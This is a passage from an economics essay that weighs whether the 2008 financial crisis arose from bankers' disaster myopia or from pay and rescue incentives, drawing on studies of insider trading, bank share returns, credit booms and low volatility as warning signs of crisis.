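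Creditors are the weak point in this explanation. If they understood the business, they would demand about $12 million a year in extra interest, and selling the insurance would no longer be profitable. They must either overlook the risk of a crash or expect the state to rescue them. So the scheme may depend on the creditors' disaster myopia even if the trader sees the danger.

The seller of the put option in Haldane's example faced a loss of about 60 times the income received. If that income had been spread evenly over the option's five years, the seller would have needed about 300 years of it to cover the loss. Haldane noted that several insurance companies had made essentially the same trade before the crisis.

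American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, was the most costly case. It sold credit default swaps, which compensate the buyer if a loan or bond goes unpaid, and by February 2009 its gross losses on them exceeded $60 billion. *Ongoing Government Assistance for American International Group (AIG)* (Webel, 2010) reports that AIG had to seek up to $173.4 billion in help from the US government, which took a 79.9% stake. Shareholders lost nearly everything, and taxpayers took on much of the remaining risk.

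It is less clear that anyone at AIG foresaw this. Joseph Cassano, who had run the unit that sold the swaps, told the official US inquiry that he "did not expect actual, economic losses on the portfolio", according to Insurance Journal's *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG’s Cassano, Goldman’s Lewis* (2010). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was telling the truth, AIG misjudged the risk of its swaps more than it knowingly ignored it. He was wrong about the losses. The economists Robert McDonald and Anna Paulson found that the securities AIG had insured lost at least $10 billion, as the Lowy Institute recounts. They also traced much of AIG's loss to a different business, outside Cassano's control, in which AIG lent out securities for cash and invested the cash.

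The inquiry found similarly mixed evidence at the banks that created collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by pools of other securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* explains that bankers earned fees on the volume they sold, and that these fees contributed to their bonuses. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, told the commission it wasn't his job to decide whether the rating agencies' assumptions were right. Chris Ricciardi, who had run Merrill Lynch's CDO desk, said he didn't track how the securities performed after the sale.

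Yet Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and UBS suffered some of the largest losses because they had kept the parts of the CDOs that seemed safest. The commission concluded that these firms "had believed their own models". A defender of the incentive view could reply that holding those parts was like selling crash insurance, which brings in a steady income and loses money only in a disaster. A trader on an annual bonus might have kept them regardless of the models' results.

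### The stress-testing meeting

Haldane gives the most direct testimony for the incentive view. Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, began holding seminars with banks about stress tests. At the first meeting, officials asked which scenarios the banks routinely used, and these turned out to be very mild. The officials asked why, and Haldane recalls wondering whether the cause was disaster myopia or the difficulty of modelling how trouble spreads between banks.

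One banker's simpler answer was that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. In a shock that severe, staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to save the bank and others in the same position. The other bankers stared at their shoes. The officials were aghast that banks might count on a rescue, but Haldane concluded that events had proved the banker right.

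In a later exercise, officials asked banks to work out the effects of a severe economic downturn. Some replied that they only did this once a year, to satisfy international capital rules, and that a new test would take months. Tests that slow can't guide daily decisions, and Haldane concluded that banks were using them to manage their regulators.

The story is one official's recollection, after the crisis, of one banker's remark. Still, the banker was admitting something embarrassing in front of regulators, and Haldane describes no one objecting. The remark shows that staff saw no point in studying a crash, but not how likely they thought one was, since a banker who put the chance at one in a thousand could have given the same answer.

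The hope of rescue is hard to remove because a government can't easily make a believable threat to let banks fail. It may announce in good times that it will save nobody, but when a large bank is about to collapse and take others with it, a rescue looks cheaper than letting it fail. Bankers know this in advance. Haldane pointed out that the banks whose failure would do the most damage therefore have the weakest reason to control their risks.

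### Hidden risks and safety in numbers

In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), which Lawrence Summers criticized at Jackson Hole, Raghuram Rajan explained how pay could have this effect across the whole financial system. He began with the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s, who earned largely fixed salaries and faced little competition. They were extremely cautious because a successful gamble brought them little, while a failed one might start a run that ended their careers.

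The managers of investment funds, pension funds and insurers who later took over much of their work were rewarded differently, with pay that rose with their returns and the amount of money they managed. Figures for American mutual funds showed that good returns brought in much more money than poor returns drove away, so managers gained more from a good year than they lost from a bad one. Clients also compared them with rival managers, which encouraged two kinds of behaviour.

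The first was taking risks that clients couldn't see. A manager who earns more by buying obviously risky shares gets little credit for skill, but one who sells guarantees against a rare default earns a steady premium and appears to produce high returns at low risk. Rajan called these tail risks because they lie at the far end, or tail, of the range of outcomes. Only a very long record would reveal them, and managers collect their pay long before then.

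Hedge funds that traded small differences between bond prices lost an average of 2.58% in their worst month from 1990 to 1997. After Russia defaulted in 1998, they lost 6.45% in September and 6.09% in October. An investor who had studied the earlier eight years of monthly returns would have seen no sign that losses this large were possible.

The second kind of behaviour was herding, or making the same investments as everyone else. Suppose a manager thinks shares are 30% too expensive but can't tell when they will fall. If he sells and prices rise for another two years, his clients leave. If he holds on and prices crash, he has done no worse than his rivals and will probably keep his job. So even managers who recognize a bubble have a reason to stay in it.

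Rajan thought the combination was especially dangerous. Herding pushes prices further from what assets are worth, which makes a sudden fall more likely. Since a sudden fall triggers the hidden losses, the managers create part of the risk they are insuring against. Low interest rates also tempt managers to take more risk. Take a hedge fund with $100 million that charges 1% of its assets plus 20% of its return. When safe bonds pay 6%, the manager can earn $2.2 million a year without taking any risk. When they pay 1%, the manager earns only $1.2 million that way, and so has a reason to look for riskier investments or borrow to make larger bets.

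Two years before the crisis, Rajan published a forecast of how pay could encourage hidden risks. But he offered it as a concern that needed more study, and he didn't measure how much pay had increased the danger. He also thought that financial development had, on balance, made the world much better off.

### What investors paid for crash insurance on banks

If investors expect the government to rescue banks, the prices of put options on bank shares should reflect that. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) compared two ways of insuring against a fall in American financial shares between 2003 and 2009: buying a separate put option on each company, or buying a single put option on an index of them all.

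An investor who owns one share in each of two banks, both priced at $100, can insure against a crash in two ways. Separate options pay the amount by which each share falls below $60, while a single option on the pair pays the amount by which their combined price falls below $120. If one share falls to $20 and the other stays at $100, the separate options pay $40 and the option on the pair pays nothing. If both fall to $20, either form of insurance pays $80. The separate options cost more because they also cover the failure of a single bank. When banks start to fall together, the difference in cost should shrink.

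Bank shares fell together during the crisis, but the gap widened between the price of insuring them with separate options and the price of insuring them with an index option. From 2003 until the crisis began in 2007, the gap had never exceeded 3.3 cents per dollar of insurance. By March 2009 it was 12.4 cents, with separate options costing about 30 cents and the index option about 18.

An expected rescue of the whole sector would explain this. Suppose the government will not let the pair of banks fall below $100 in total. The option on the pair can then pay at most $20. But one bank can still fall to $20 if the other is worth $80, so a separate option on it can still pay $40. The guarantee therefore makes insurance on the sector much cheaper, but insurance on single banks only a little cheaper.

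Kelly and colleagues tested this explanation. After adjusting for changes in risk, they found that the gap widened by an average of 31% in the five days after announcements that made a rescue more likely, and narrowed by 38% after announcements that made one less likely. No such gap opened in 2000–2002, when technology shares crashed by a similar amount but nobody expected the government to rescue technology companies. They estimated that expected rescues were worth an average of $282 billion to financial companies' shareholders, though they warned that the figure depends on their model.

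This is strong evidence that investors counted on a rescue once the crisis had begun, but much weaker evidence of what they believed during the boom. The small gap before 2007 may mean that few investors expected a rescue, or that they thought a crash too unlikely for a rescue to affect the price. If the second is right, investors were neglecting the danger. Option prices reflect what investors believed, and bank managers may have believed something else.

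### Separating incentives from forgetting

If bankers knew the danger and ignored it for gain, they should have protected their own money, for example by selling shares in their own banks before the crash. Bankers who had forgotten the danger, or had reasonably concluded from the calm that it was small, would have had no reason to sell. Studies of what insiders did with their own money can therefore test this view.

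If the incentive view is right, risk-taking should also follow pay and guarantees, however long ago the last crisis was. Two banks in the same city and year should behave differently if one pays annual bonuses and the other makes its managers wait ten years for them. The predictions of the incentive view and disaster myopia should differ most just after a large rescue. Bankers who judge by memory should then be cautious because they remember the crash clearly, while bankers who respond to incentives should be bolder because the rescue has shown that the government will pay. Haldane worried in 2009 that each new round of support was doing nothing to weaken the expectation of help.

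The two explanations are harder to separate in a long boom, because incentives change as memories fade. Guttentag and Herring observed that when lending is profitable, loan officers gain influence over a bank's policy at the expense of the staff who limit risk. Haldane described the same shift in the years leading up to 2007. Rising risk late in a boom could therefore result from fading memories, risk managers having less influence, or both.

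Guttentag and Herring saw short-term pay as a cause of disaster myopia as well as a danger in its own right. A consultant told them that most large American banks tied executives' incentive pay to annual performance. A loan officer on such a plan who expects to work elsewhere in three years gains nothing by finding out whether the yearly chance of a default is 4% or 1%, so the officer's estimate of the risk goes uncorrected as the memory of past defaults fades.

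Guttentag and Herring also thought the hope of rescue gave banks a reason to copy one another. The government may let one bank fail if it lends far too much to Mexico, but it has to help if every large bank does so, because a default then threatens the whole system. A cautious bank could therefore see its rivals' large loans as a reason to lend more, while a forgetful one could take them as evidence that the loans were safe.

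## Did people before 2008 believe the risk was small?

What people in finance did with their own money before the crash is better evidence of their beliefs than what they told investigators afterwards. Forecasts from before the crash and the prices of bank shares and bonds also help show whether people misjudged the risk, took it because of bad incentives, or knew about it and priced it fairly.

### Mortgage managers and their own homes

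In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used property records to test whether people in the mortgage business saw the housing crash coming. They used the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference to pick 400 mid-level managers who invested in or issued mortgage securities. They compared these managers with 400 share analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing.

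A manager who foresaw the crash should have sold property between 2004 and 2006, or at least not bought more. But in 2005 the managers bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacement homes for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap between managers and analysts remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for how many people already owned several homes, while the gap with the lawyers could have been chance. The gap between managers and analysts was also wider in Southern California than in New York, although prices rose faster in Southern California and later fell further. That comparison is based on a small sample, since only 52 of the managers and analysts owned homes in Southern California.

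Higher pay might explain the purchases, since the average income of managers who bought homes rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. But someone who expected a housing crash would also have expected mortgage bonuses to disappear, and would have bought cautiously. The managers instead went from paying 3.2 times their income for a home to 3.4 times. Between 2007 and 2009 they sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had overestimated how long the high pay would last.

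Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's property trades with keeping the homes that person owned in 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it had cost the analysts. Managers who worked for sellers of mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who worked for buyers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the sellers knew they were passing on bad loans.

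The study rules out that managers confidently expected an imminent crash, but not that they had milder worries. A manager who put the chance of a crash at 15% might still have bought a beach house. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other investments, which in some cases may have included bets against housing, though they note that such bets were difficult and costly. Incentives may also have contributed even if the managers' optimism was sincere, because people who earn their living from mortgages may come to believe that mortgages are sound.

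### Bank chiefs and their shares

Chief executives had much more to lose. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the heads of 95 American banks, who held an average of $61.5 million in their own bank's shares at the end of 2006. By the end of 2008 they had lost an average of $31.5 million on those shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of them reported selling no shares. Executives must also report contracts that protect them against a fall in the share price, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for these but found none.

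Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse in the crisis. A stake one standard deviation larger went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. If the trouble had come from chief executives with little to lose, these banks should have done better.

These results are evidence against the idea that chief executives expected a crash and deceived their shareholders. They are weaker evidence against Bebchuk and Spamann's version of the incentive view, in which shareholders gain from risky bets because creditors bear some of the losses. A chief executive who understood such a bet could reasonably have kept his shares and hoped to win.

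*Anticipating the Financial Crisis* (Peydró, Akin and Marin, 2016) found signs of foresight in insiders' earlier share sales. It examined 170 American banks and counted the shares insiders sold between January 2005 and March 2006, just before house prices peaked. When the increase in sales by a bank's top five executives was one standard deviation larger, the bank's shares returned 7.3 percentage points less in the crisis. At banks with above-average exposure to property, the difference was 13.3 points. Sales by independent directors and middle-ranking officers, who knew less about the bank's risks, didn't predict its returns.

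Peydró and colleagues see no conflict between their findings and those of Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who studied executives' share sales in 2007 and 2008. Executives who sell just before bad news risk prosecution, so those who expect trouble should sell early and then stop. The chief executive of Lehman Brothers, for example, sold $98 million of shares in 2005, up from $20 million the year before.

But most of the sales were modest. At the median bank, the top five executives together sold 0.12% of the company in those five quarters. Sales rose at 71% of the banks, but this compares five quarters with the previous four, so some increase was likely anyway. The main result is also about differences between banks, so executives at the riskier ones may have known that their shares were expensive without expecting a general crisis. Peydró and colleagues accept that the executives needed no special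 talent for prediction to sell as they did.

Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, disagrees about the timing. He found no difference in trading before 2006 between insiders at banks with high and low exposure to housing. From mid-2006, when house prices first fell, insiders at the exposed banks were 20% more likely to sell. This suggests they changed their minds when the market turned. Peydró and colleagues, who had about twice as many banks and concentrated on the top five executives, found that sales after mid-2006 did not predict losses. Until someone settles that disagreement, the insider evidence supports only the claim that some executives probably knew their bank was riskier than others, but few behaved as if they expected ruin.

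### Analysts who calculated the losses

Lenders could have gone wrong about mortgages in two ways. They might have underestimated how many borrowers would default if house prices fell, or how likely prices were to fall. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, separated these errors with a simple identity:

growth in foreclosures = (change in foreclosures for a given change in prices) × (change in prices)

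They then read what analysts at five large banks had written between 2004 and 2006 about subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records). In August 2005 one bank, which Econlib (2013) identifies as Lehman Brothers, published five scenarios with a probability for each.

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% |
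| Base | slowing to +5% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% |

The analysts calculated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 11.1% of its value in their pessimistic scenario and 17.1% in their meltdown scenario. House prices over the next three years turned out slightly worse than the meltdown scenario assumed. By the autumn of 2008, market prices implied losses of between 17% and 22% on similar pools, so the analysts had estimated the losses well.

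The analysts gave the meltdown only a 5% probability, so the 17.1% loss they calculated for it had almost no effect on the price of the loans. That loss added less than 0.9 percentage points to the average loss, compared with more than 5 points if the probability had been 30%. The analysts didn't discuss the meltdown's effects, although their own tables implied widespread defaults even among highly rated securities.

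Other banks' analysts also understood the danger of falling house prices. The rating agency Standard & Poor's was the exception. It tested a scenario in which house prices fell by 30% for half of the loans and 10% for the rest, and predicted losses of 5.8%. Analysts at one bank ran the same scenario, predicted losses more than twice as large, and complained that the agency greatly understated the risk. Yet they too remained optimistic about subprime loans, because they thought such a fall was unlikely.

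That bank's analysts wrote in December 2005 that the risk of a national fall in house prices "appears remote", because American prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. This was weak evidence, because even if a fall had a 4% chance each year, there would be about a one-in-four chance of 33 years without one. Analysts at another bank pointed out that the record looked so good only because it ignored inflation. In real terms, house prices had fallen many times.

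The learning view can explain much of this, since the analysts relied on a calm historical record and openly cited it. The disaster-myopia view can explain why they gave so little attention to a scenario whose losses they had already calculated, though they put its probability at 5% rather than zero. They were also slow to change their minds. In its regular reports on house prices, one bank saw signs of stabilisation from December 2006 to March 2007 and said in September that prices were "near the bottom". Its November report was titled "UGLY! Double digit declines in August and September".

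Analysts at banks that sold mortgage securities had a reason to sound optimistic, so they may not have believed the probabilities they published. However, analysts trying to hide the danger would have been unlikely to publish a table showing losses of 17%. The home purchases that Cheng and colleagues found also suggest that people in the business expected home prices to hold up.

It is harder to tell whether 5% was a mistake. A crash is five times as likely if its true probability is 25% rather than 5%, so a single crash is only limited evidence that 5% was too low. Researchers would need to study many booms to show that investors get such probabilities wrong.

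### Bank shares after credit booms

Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, studied bank shares in 20 rich economies from 1920 to 2012. Bank shareholders have strong reasons to watch for a crisis, because they often lose heavily in one while governments protect depositors and other creditors. For each country, Baron and Xiong measured how much bank lending had grown relative to the size of the economy over the previous three years, then looked at what happened to bank shares after growth above the 95th percentile.

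After extreme credit growth, the excess return on bank shares (their return minus the return on a safe asset) averaged −17.9% over the next two years and −37.3% over the next three. Crashes in bank shares also became more likely. If investors had seen this coming, they would have paid less for the shares, and their later returns would have been higher.

An example with invented numbers shows why a negative average return is strong evidence that buyers underestimated the risk. A bank share costs $100. In three years it will be worth $125 if there is no crash and $25 if there is one, while $100 in safe bonds will grow to $106. If the chance of a crash is 10%, the share will be worth $115 on average, and the $9 difference from the bonds is the risk premium. If the chance is 50%, the share will be worth only $75 on average, and a buyer who knew this would pay no more than about $71 for it, even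 if he didn't mind risk. On average, the share will be worth more than the bonds only if the chance of a crash is below 19%.

A greater appetite for risk can therefore shrink the excess return towards zero, but can't easily push it far below. People accept an average loss on some things, such as fire insurance, because these pay out when money is most needed. Bank shares instead collapse in crises, when many people also lose income. Hope of a government rescue doesn't solve the puzzle either, because rescues that saved shareholders would have raised their actual returns. Investors must at least have expected more generous rescues than they got.

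A better defence of the incentive view is that many shareholders are fund managers, and if they herd as Rajan described, prices can stay too high even if the managers see the danger. But this works only if their clients don't see the danger, or judge managers only against their rivals. Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders failed to recognise the risks bankers were taking, so giving shareholders more control over banks probably wouldn't prevent crises.

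A defender of the learning view could say that investors did their best with what they knew. Baron and Xiong identified each boom using only earlier data, so an investor at the time could have recognised that credit was growing unusually fast. But an investor in 1928 didn't have a record of what had happened to bank shares after such booms in twenty countries. The finding shows that prices didn't reflect a danger, but not necessarily that investors reasoned badly. This defence is weaker for investors in 2006, who had many more examples to learn from.

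### Credit spreads before crises

Lenders also seem to have been unworried before crises. Krishnamurthy and Muir (2025), in *How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis*, found that credit spreads tend to be low while lending grows quickly before a crisis, then jump when it begins. According to *Is Risk Mispriced* (2023), in the years before a crisis spreads are about 25% below their average. If a spread is normally two percentage points and ordinary defaults cost 1.5 points, a 25% fall leaves lenders with nothing to cover a shock.

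The combination of low spreads and fast lending suggests that lenders drove the boom by becoming more willing to lend. If borrowers had simply wanted more loans, they would have bid up the price of credit, and spreads would have risen. Krishnamurthy and Muir read the jump in spreads at the start of a crisis as a sign of surprise, and in the 2017 version of their paper they wrote that the earlier spreads "appear too low".

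Low spreads are weaker evidence of a mistake than negative excess returns, though. Lenders would also accept thinner spreads if they had become more tolerant of risk, and a crisis would surprise even those who had drawn reasonable conclusions from a calm period. The milder results in *Is Risk Mispriced*, which covers 17 countries over 140 years, are also ambiguous. An increase of one standard deviation in credit growth lowers the expected excess return on shares by about 2 percentage points, and a fall of that size could come from either over-optimism or a greater appetite for risk. A greater appetite for risk becomes an implausible explanation only after the most extreme booms.

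### Investors who expect too many crashes

Other evidence suggests that people overestimate the chance of disaster. The economists William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Robert Shiller analysed surveys from 1989 to 2015 that asked American investors the chance of a crash like those of October 1929 or October 1987 in the next six months. Typical answers were 10% or more. Since 1929, one-day crashes of that size had occurred in two of more than 170 half-years, or about 1%.

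The equity premium, which Cogley and Sargent attributed to excessive pessimism, could instead reflect a well-founded fear of disaster. For American shares, it averaged roughly six percentage points a year over the twentieth century. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors demanded this extra return because of the risk of a rare economic collapse, and Robert Barro later supported the idea with data on wars and depressions in many countries.

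The argument depends on how much more money is worth to people in a disaster. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and reduces both consumption and share prices by 40%. The average loss on shares is then only 0.8 percentage points a year. But in the standard model, with a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth 1/0.6⁴, or about 7.7 times as much to people who have lost 40% of their consumption as it is in normal times. Investors will therefore demand 7.7 × 0.8, or about 6.2 points a year, to bear the risk. Shares earn high returns in this example because investors correctly account for disasters.

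However, Barro's theory explains the average return over many decades, and investors can demand enough compensation for disaster risk on average but too little during a boom. The theory is also hard to test because nobody can observe how likely investors think a disaster is.

In *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions* (emlyon, December 2025), Camille Cornand, Brice Corgnet and Pauline Gandré describe an experiment that measured that belief directly. In 2023 and 2024 they asked 346 finance experts and 590 other people in France how often economic disasters, meaning deep and lasting falls in output of more than 10%, had occurred in 42 countries since 1870. The correct answer was 3% a year. The experts' average guess was 15%, and the other participants' was 21.8%.

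Participants then divided money between a safe asset and a risky one that lost value in a disaster. Those who overestimated the danger put too little into the risky asset. When the researchers told them the true frequency, they lowered their estimates and took more risk. Among the non-experts, the correction worked less well if it came with descriptions of recent cases, such as the Greek debt crisis and the pandemic.

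### How people can fear crashes and miss one

These findings contradict the claim that people always underestimate rare shocks, but people could still underestimate them during booms, when the risk is higher. Suppose a crash has a 1% yearly chance in normal times and a 20% chance late in a credit boom. Investors who estimate 15% in normal times and 8% in the boom overestimate the risk most of the time but underestimate it when it is highest. Averaging their answers over many years would show only that they overestimated it.

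People's estimates also depend on the type of disaster. The American survey questions mentioned two famous crashes, which brought examples to mind. The mortgage analysts of 2005 had no national fall in house prices in their data. Both results fit the availability heuristic, by which people overestimate disasters they can easily picture and neglect those they can't. Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller found further support for it when investors gave higher probabilities of a crash after recent market falls and gloomy press coverage.

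Similarly, the French participants answered soon after the pandemic, when the disaster-myopia view would predict high estimates. Asking people the same question after twenty calm years would be a better test. Gennaioli and colleagues' theories of overreaction also predict excessive fear after bad news.

The people who fear a crash may also not be the ones who set prices. A worried investor can avoid bank shares and leave them to optimists. To push the price down, he would have to bet against the shares, which is expensive and can ruin him if prices keep rising. So most investors may overestimate the chance of a crash while those who own bank shares or make the loans neglect it.

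### One housing crash and nineteen episodes

Cheng and colleagues studied 1,200 people, but all of them lived through the same housing boom. If prices had kept rising until 2010, the managers' home purchases would have looked shrewd, and researchers might have taken the same records as proof of inside knowledge. The studies of bank executives also cover only one crisis, so they can show how people's beliefs differed before it, but not whether bankers usually misjudge the danger.

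To avoid hindsight, Gerardi and colleagues fitted their model only to data that existed at the time, on home purchases in Massachusetts from 2000 to 2004, when prices were rising. They then gave it the actual path of prices afterwards. It predicted about 85% of the foreclosures that had occurred by the end of 2007 among subprime borrowers who bought in 2004, and 63% among those who bought in 2005. Lenders could therefore have known roughly how a fall in prices would affect foreclosures. Predicting whether prices would fall was harder, and economists in 2005 disagreed even about whether houses were overpriced.

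Löffler (2009) argued that traditional risk models were not to blame for the banks' surprise. He suspected that risk managers had failed to use them or that their superiors had overruled them. A risk manager who never ran the models may have sincerely believed the risk was small, but a superior who overruled the results had at least been warned.

Baron and Xiong's data cover many more crises, but countries often have them at the same time. Grouping the extreme credit booms into separate historical episodes, such as the Great Depression and the Asian crisis of 1997–98, left only 19. Average returns were still significantly negative, and they were also negative in 1950–2003, which leaves out both the Depression and the crisis of 2007–8. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The three-year figure is −37.3%, but by the usual calculation of the margin of error, the true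 average could be anywhere from about −8% to −66%. This whole range is below zero, which is why the case that investors were mistaken, and not merely unlucky, rests more on these episodes together than on 2008 alone.

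## Does calm foretell a crisis?

People who say that calm breeds crises may mean that crises follow low volatility, that they follow rapid growth in lending, or that lenders take more risk as their memory of the last crisis fades. These conditions don't always occur together. Where the law keeps banks under tight control, share prices can stay steady for twenty years while banks take few risks. A lending boom can also begin five years after a crisis, when everyone still remembers it. Disaster myopia depends on fading memory, but Minsky's debt mechanism can work without it.

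### Five calm years

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether crises follow low volatility in 60 countries, using share prices that go back to 1800 for Britain and the United States. For each country and year, they calculated the standard deviation of twelve monthly returns after inflation and compared it with a slow-moving trend, fitted only to data available by that year. They measured low volatility as the shortfall below this trend, or zero if volatility was above it. If the trend is steady at 16% and volatility in five successive years is 13%, 14%, 15%, 17% and 16%, the shortfalls are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points, an average of 1.2.

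The level of volatility did not predict crises once Danielsson and colleagues controlled for inflation, public debt and other conditions. One likely reason is that normal volatility differs between countries. A volatility of 20% would be high for a typical rich country, where the average is 16%, but very low for Turkey, where it is over 50%. Danielsson and colleagues also found weak evidence that unusually high volatility makes a crisis more likely. If unusually low and unusually high volatility both raise the risk, a test of the level alone will tend to miss both effects.

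Low volatility did predict crises. *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (2018), a short summary by the same economists of their work, reports that a 1% fall in volatility below trend over five years raises the probability of a crisis by 1.01%. The estimates in the full paper show that these are percentage points. The model's coefficient is 0.31, so each point of average shortfall multiplies the odds of a crisis by e^0.31, or about 1.36. If the yearly chance is normally 3%, roughly the average in the data, a one-point shortfall raises it to about 4%, rather than 3.03%, and a three-point shortfall raises it to about 7%.

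The effect of each point was largest, at 1.01 percentage points, when Danielsson and colleagues averaged the shortfall over five years. It was 0.64 points for one year and 0.84 for ten, and over eleven years it was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that people eventually see a long calm as normal and stop taking extra risk because of it. Disaster myopia, by contrast, should keep growing for decades. But their method is poorly suited to very long calms, because the trend falls with volatility until there is no shortfall left to measure.

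They also tested how calm might lead to a crisis. In data on 37 countries since the 1960s, credit tended to rise above its trend after calm years. Banks' leverage rose too, although that result rests on only 118 observations. Both findings fit the idea that banks expand when measured risk falls, whether or not their staff remember past crises.

The relationship doesn't hold in every period. Danielsson and colleagues found no effect before 1914, when only the wealthiest people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. They also found none from 1967 to 2006 in a sample of 24 mostly rich countries, more than half of which had no crisis.

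Because crises often strike many countries at once, the study also groups them into 48 episodes. Volatility in the five years before an episode averaged 0.53 points below trend, which is barely statistically significant. But it was below trend before only 27 episodes and above trend before the other 21. The average also depends heavily on six episodes between 1989 and 2001: three in Argentina and one each in Peru, Indonesia and Mexico. Without those six, the average would be 0.18 points above trend. The main model is better evidence than this average because it compares crisis years with ordinary ones. Still, the episodes show that many crises begin without unusual calm beforehand.

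### Fast lending and rising prices

Growth in lending is a more direct sign of risk-taking than steady share prices. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, Schularick and Taylor (2012) collected figures on bank loans in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2008. A crisis began in just under 4% of the years. When inflation-adjusted lending had grown one standard deviation faster over the previous five years (about 7 percentage points a year), the chance of a crisis was 2.8 percentage points higher.

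Economists score such warning signs by the probability that the indicator was higher for a randomly chosen year in which a crisis began than for a randomly chosen year in which none did. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Low volatility scored 0.76 in Danielsson and colleagues' data. Schularick and Taylor's main model scored 0.72, but 0.65 when they forecast the years after 1983 using only earlier data.

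Such scores can overstate how well a model forecasts if it includes terms for particular periods. When Schularick and Taylor gave one version of their model a separate term for each year, its score rose to 0.95, but no forecaster could know those terms in advance. Danielsson and colleagues' main model has terms for each decade and region. When they removed these, low volatility still predicted crises, but a measure of the model's fit fell from 0.106 to 0.029. If the model that scored 0.76 kept those terms, a real forecaster would do worse. In a stricter test, Danielsson and colleagues forecast crises after 1980 from earlier data, and low volatility still had some predictive power.

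In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) studied 42 countries since 1950 and found that credit growth alone predicted crises only modestly, but that combining it with asset price growth revealed a much stronger pattern. They defined a "red zone" in which three-year credit growth is in the top fifth of all cases and asset price growth is in the top third. A country enters the business red zone when business debt has risen by more than about 9% of GDP and share prices by more than about 30% after inflation. The household red zone thresholds are about 7.6% of GDP for household debt and about 13.5% for house prices.

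When debt and asset prices had both grown quickly (the "red zone"), a crisis began within three years in 45% of business cases and 37% of household cases, compared with about 7% when neither had grown quickly. When business debt grew just as fast but share price growth was in the bottom third, a crisis followed only 19% of the time. Greenwood and colleagues interpret fast lending with rising prices as a sign that lenders have become more willing to lend.

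They set these thresholds using the whole period, including years that a forecaster could not yet have seen. But the results were similar when they used only past data, and when they ended the analysis before the 2008 crisis. This is good evidence against the view that crises are unpredictable, which they attribute to Ben Bernanke and other officials who managed the 2008 crisis. It also strengthens Baron and Xiong's finding about poor returns on bank shares after credit booms, since investors were not demanding higher returns for a risk that past data could partly have revealed.

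However, a red zone is not necessarily calm, because share prices that rise by 30% in three years may swing widely on the way. The finding supports the claim that booms lead to crises more directly than the claim that calm does. It also does not explain why lenders take more risk in a boom.

### Why most alarms are false

Crises are so rare that most warnings from even a fairly good indicator will be false. Suppose crises begin in 3% of country-years, or 30 out of 1,000. An alarm that goes off before 70% of the crises and in 30% of the other 970 years, which is roughly what a score of 0.76 allows, would give 21 correct warnings and 291 false ones, so about 93% of its warnings would be false. A stricter alarm that goes off in only 5% of ordinary years would catch about a quarter of the crises. It would give about 8 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so about six in seven would still be false.

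Greenwood and colleagues' alarms do better, partly because a crisis has three years to arrive after each one. The table shows how their results change as the alarm gets stricter. In their looser "yellow zone", credit growth only has to be in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

| Alarm | Country-years with an alarm | Crisis within three years | Crises that followed an alarm |
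|---|---|---|---|
| Business and household red zones together | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

Almost four-fifths of the strictest alarm's warnings are correct, but it misses most crises. The loosest alarm catches most crises, but four-fifths of its warnings are false. The percentages for the strict alarms are less certain than they look, because a single boom can keep a country in the red zone for several years.

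Some of the false alarms were correct but early. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and the crisis began in 2007. The warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false because no crisis followed within three years. A lender who acted on them would have lost business for four or five years before the crisis began.

A false alarm does not mean that the estimated probability was wrong. If the chance of a crisis after a warning is 45%, 55% of warnings should be false alarms, but a lender still has good reason to charge more and hold more capital. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that governments should ignore the warnings only if acting on a false alarm does far more harm than missing a crisis.

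The same arithmetic partly supports the learning view. Even after five years with volatility three points below trend, there is about a 93% chance that no crisis will begin in the next year. A lender who expects the calm to continue will usually be right. But he would be wrong to conclude that the danger is lower than normal, since Danielsson and colleagues' estimates suggest it is more than twice as high.

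### What people remember

Data on volatility and credit can't show whether anyone has forgotten a crisis. Researchers have studied memory by comparing people who lived through bad markets with people who did not.

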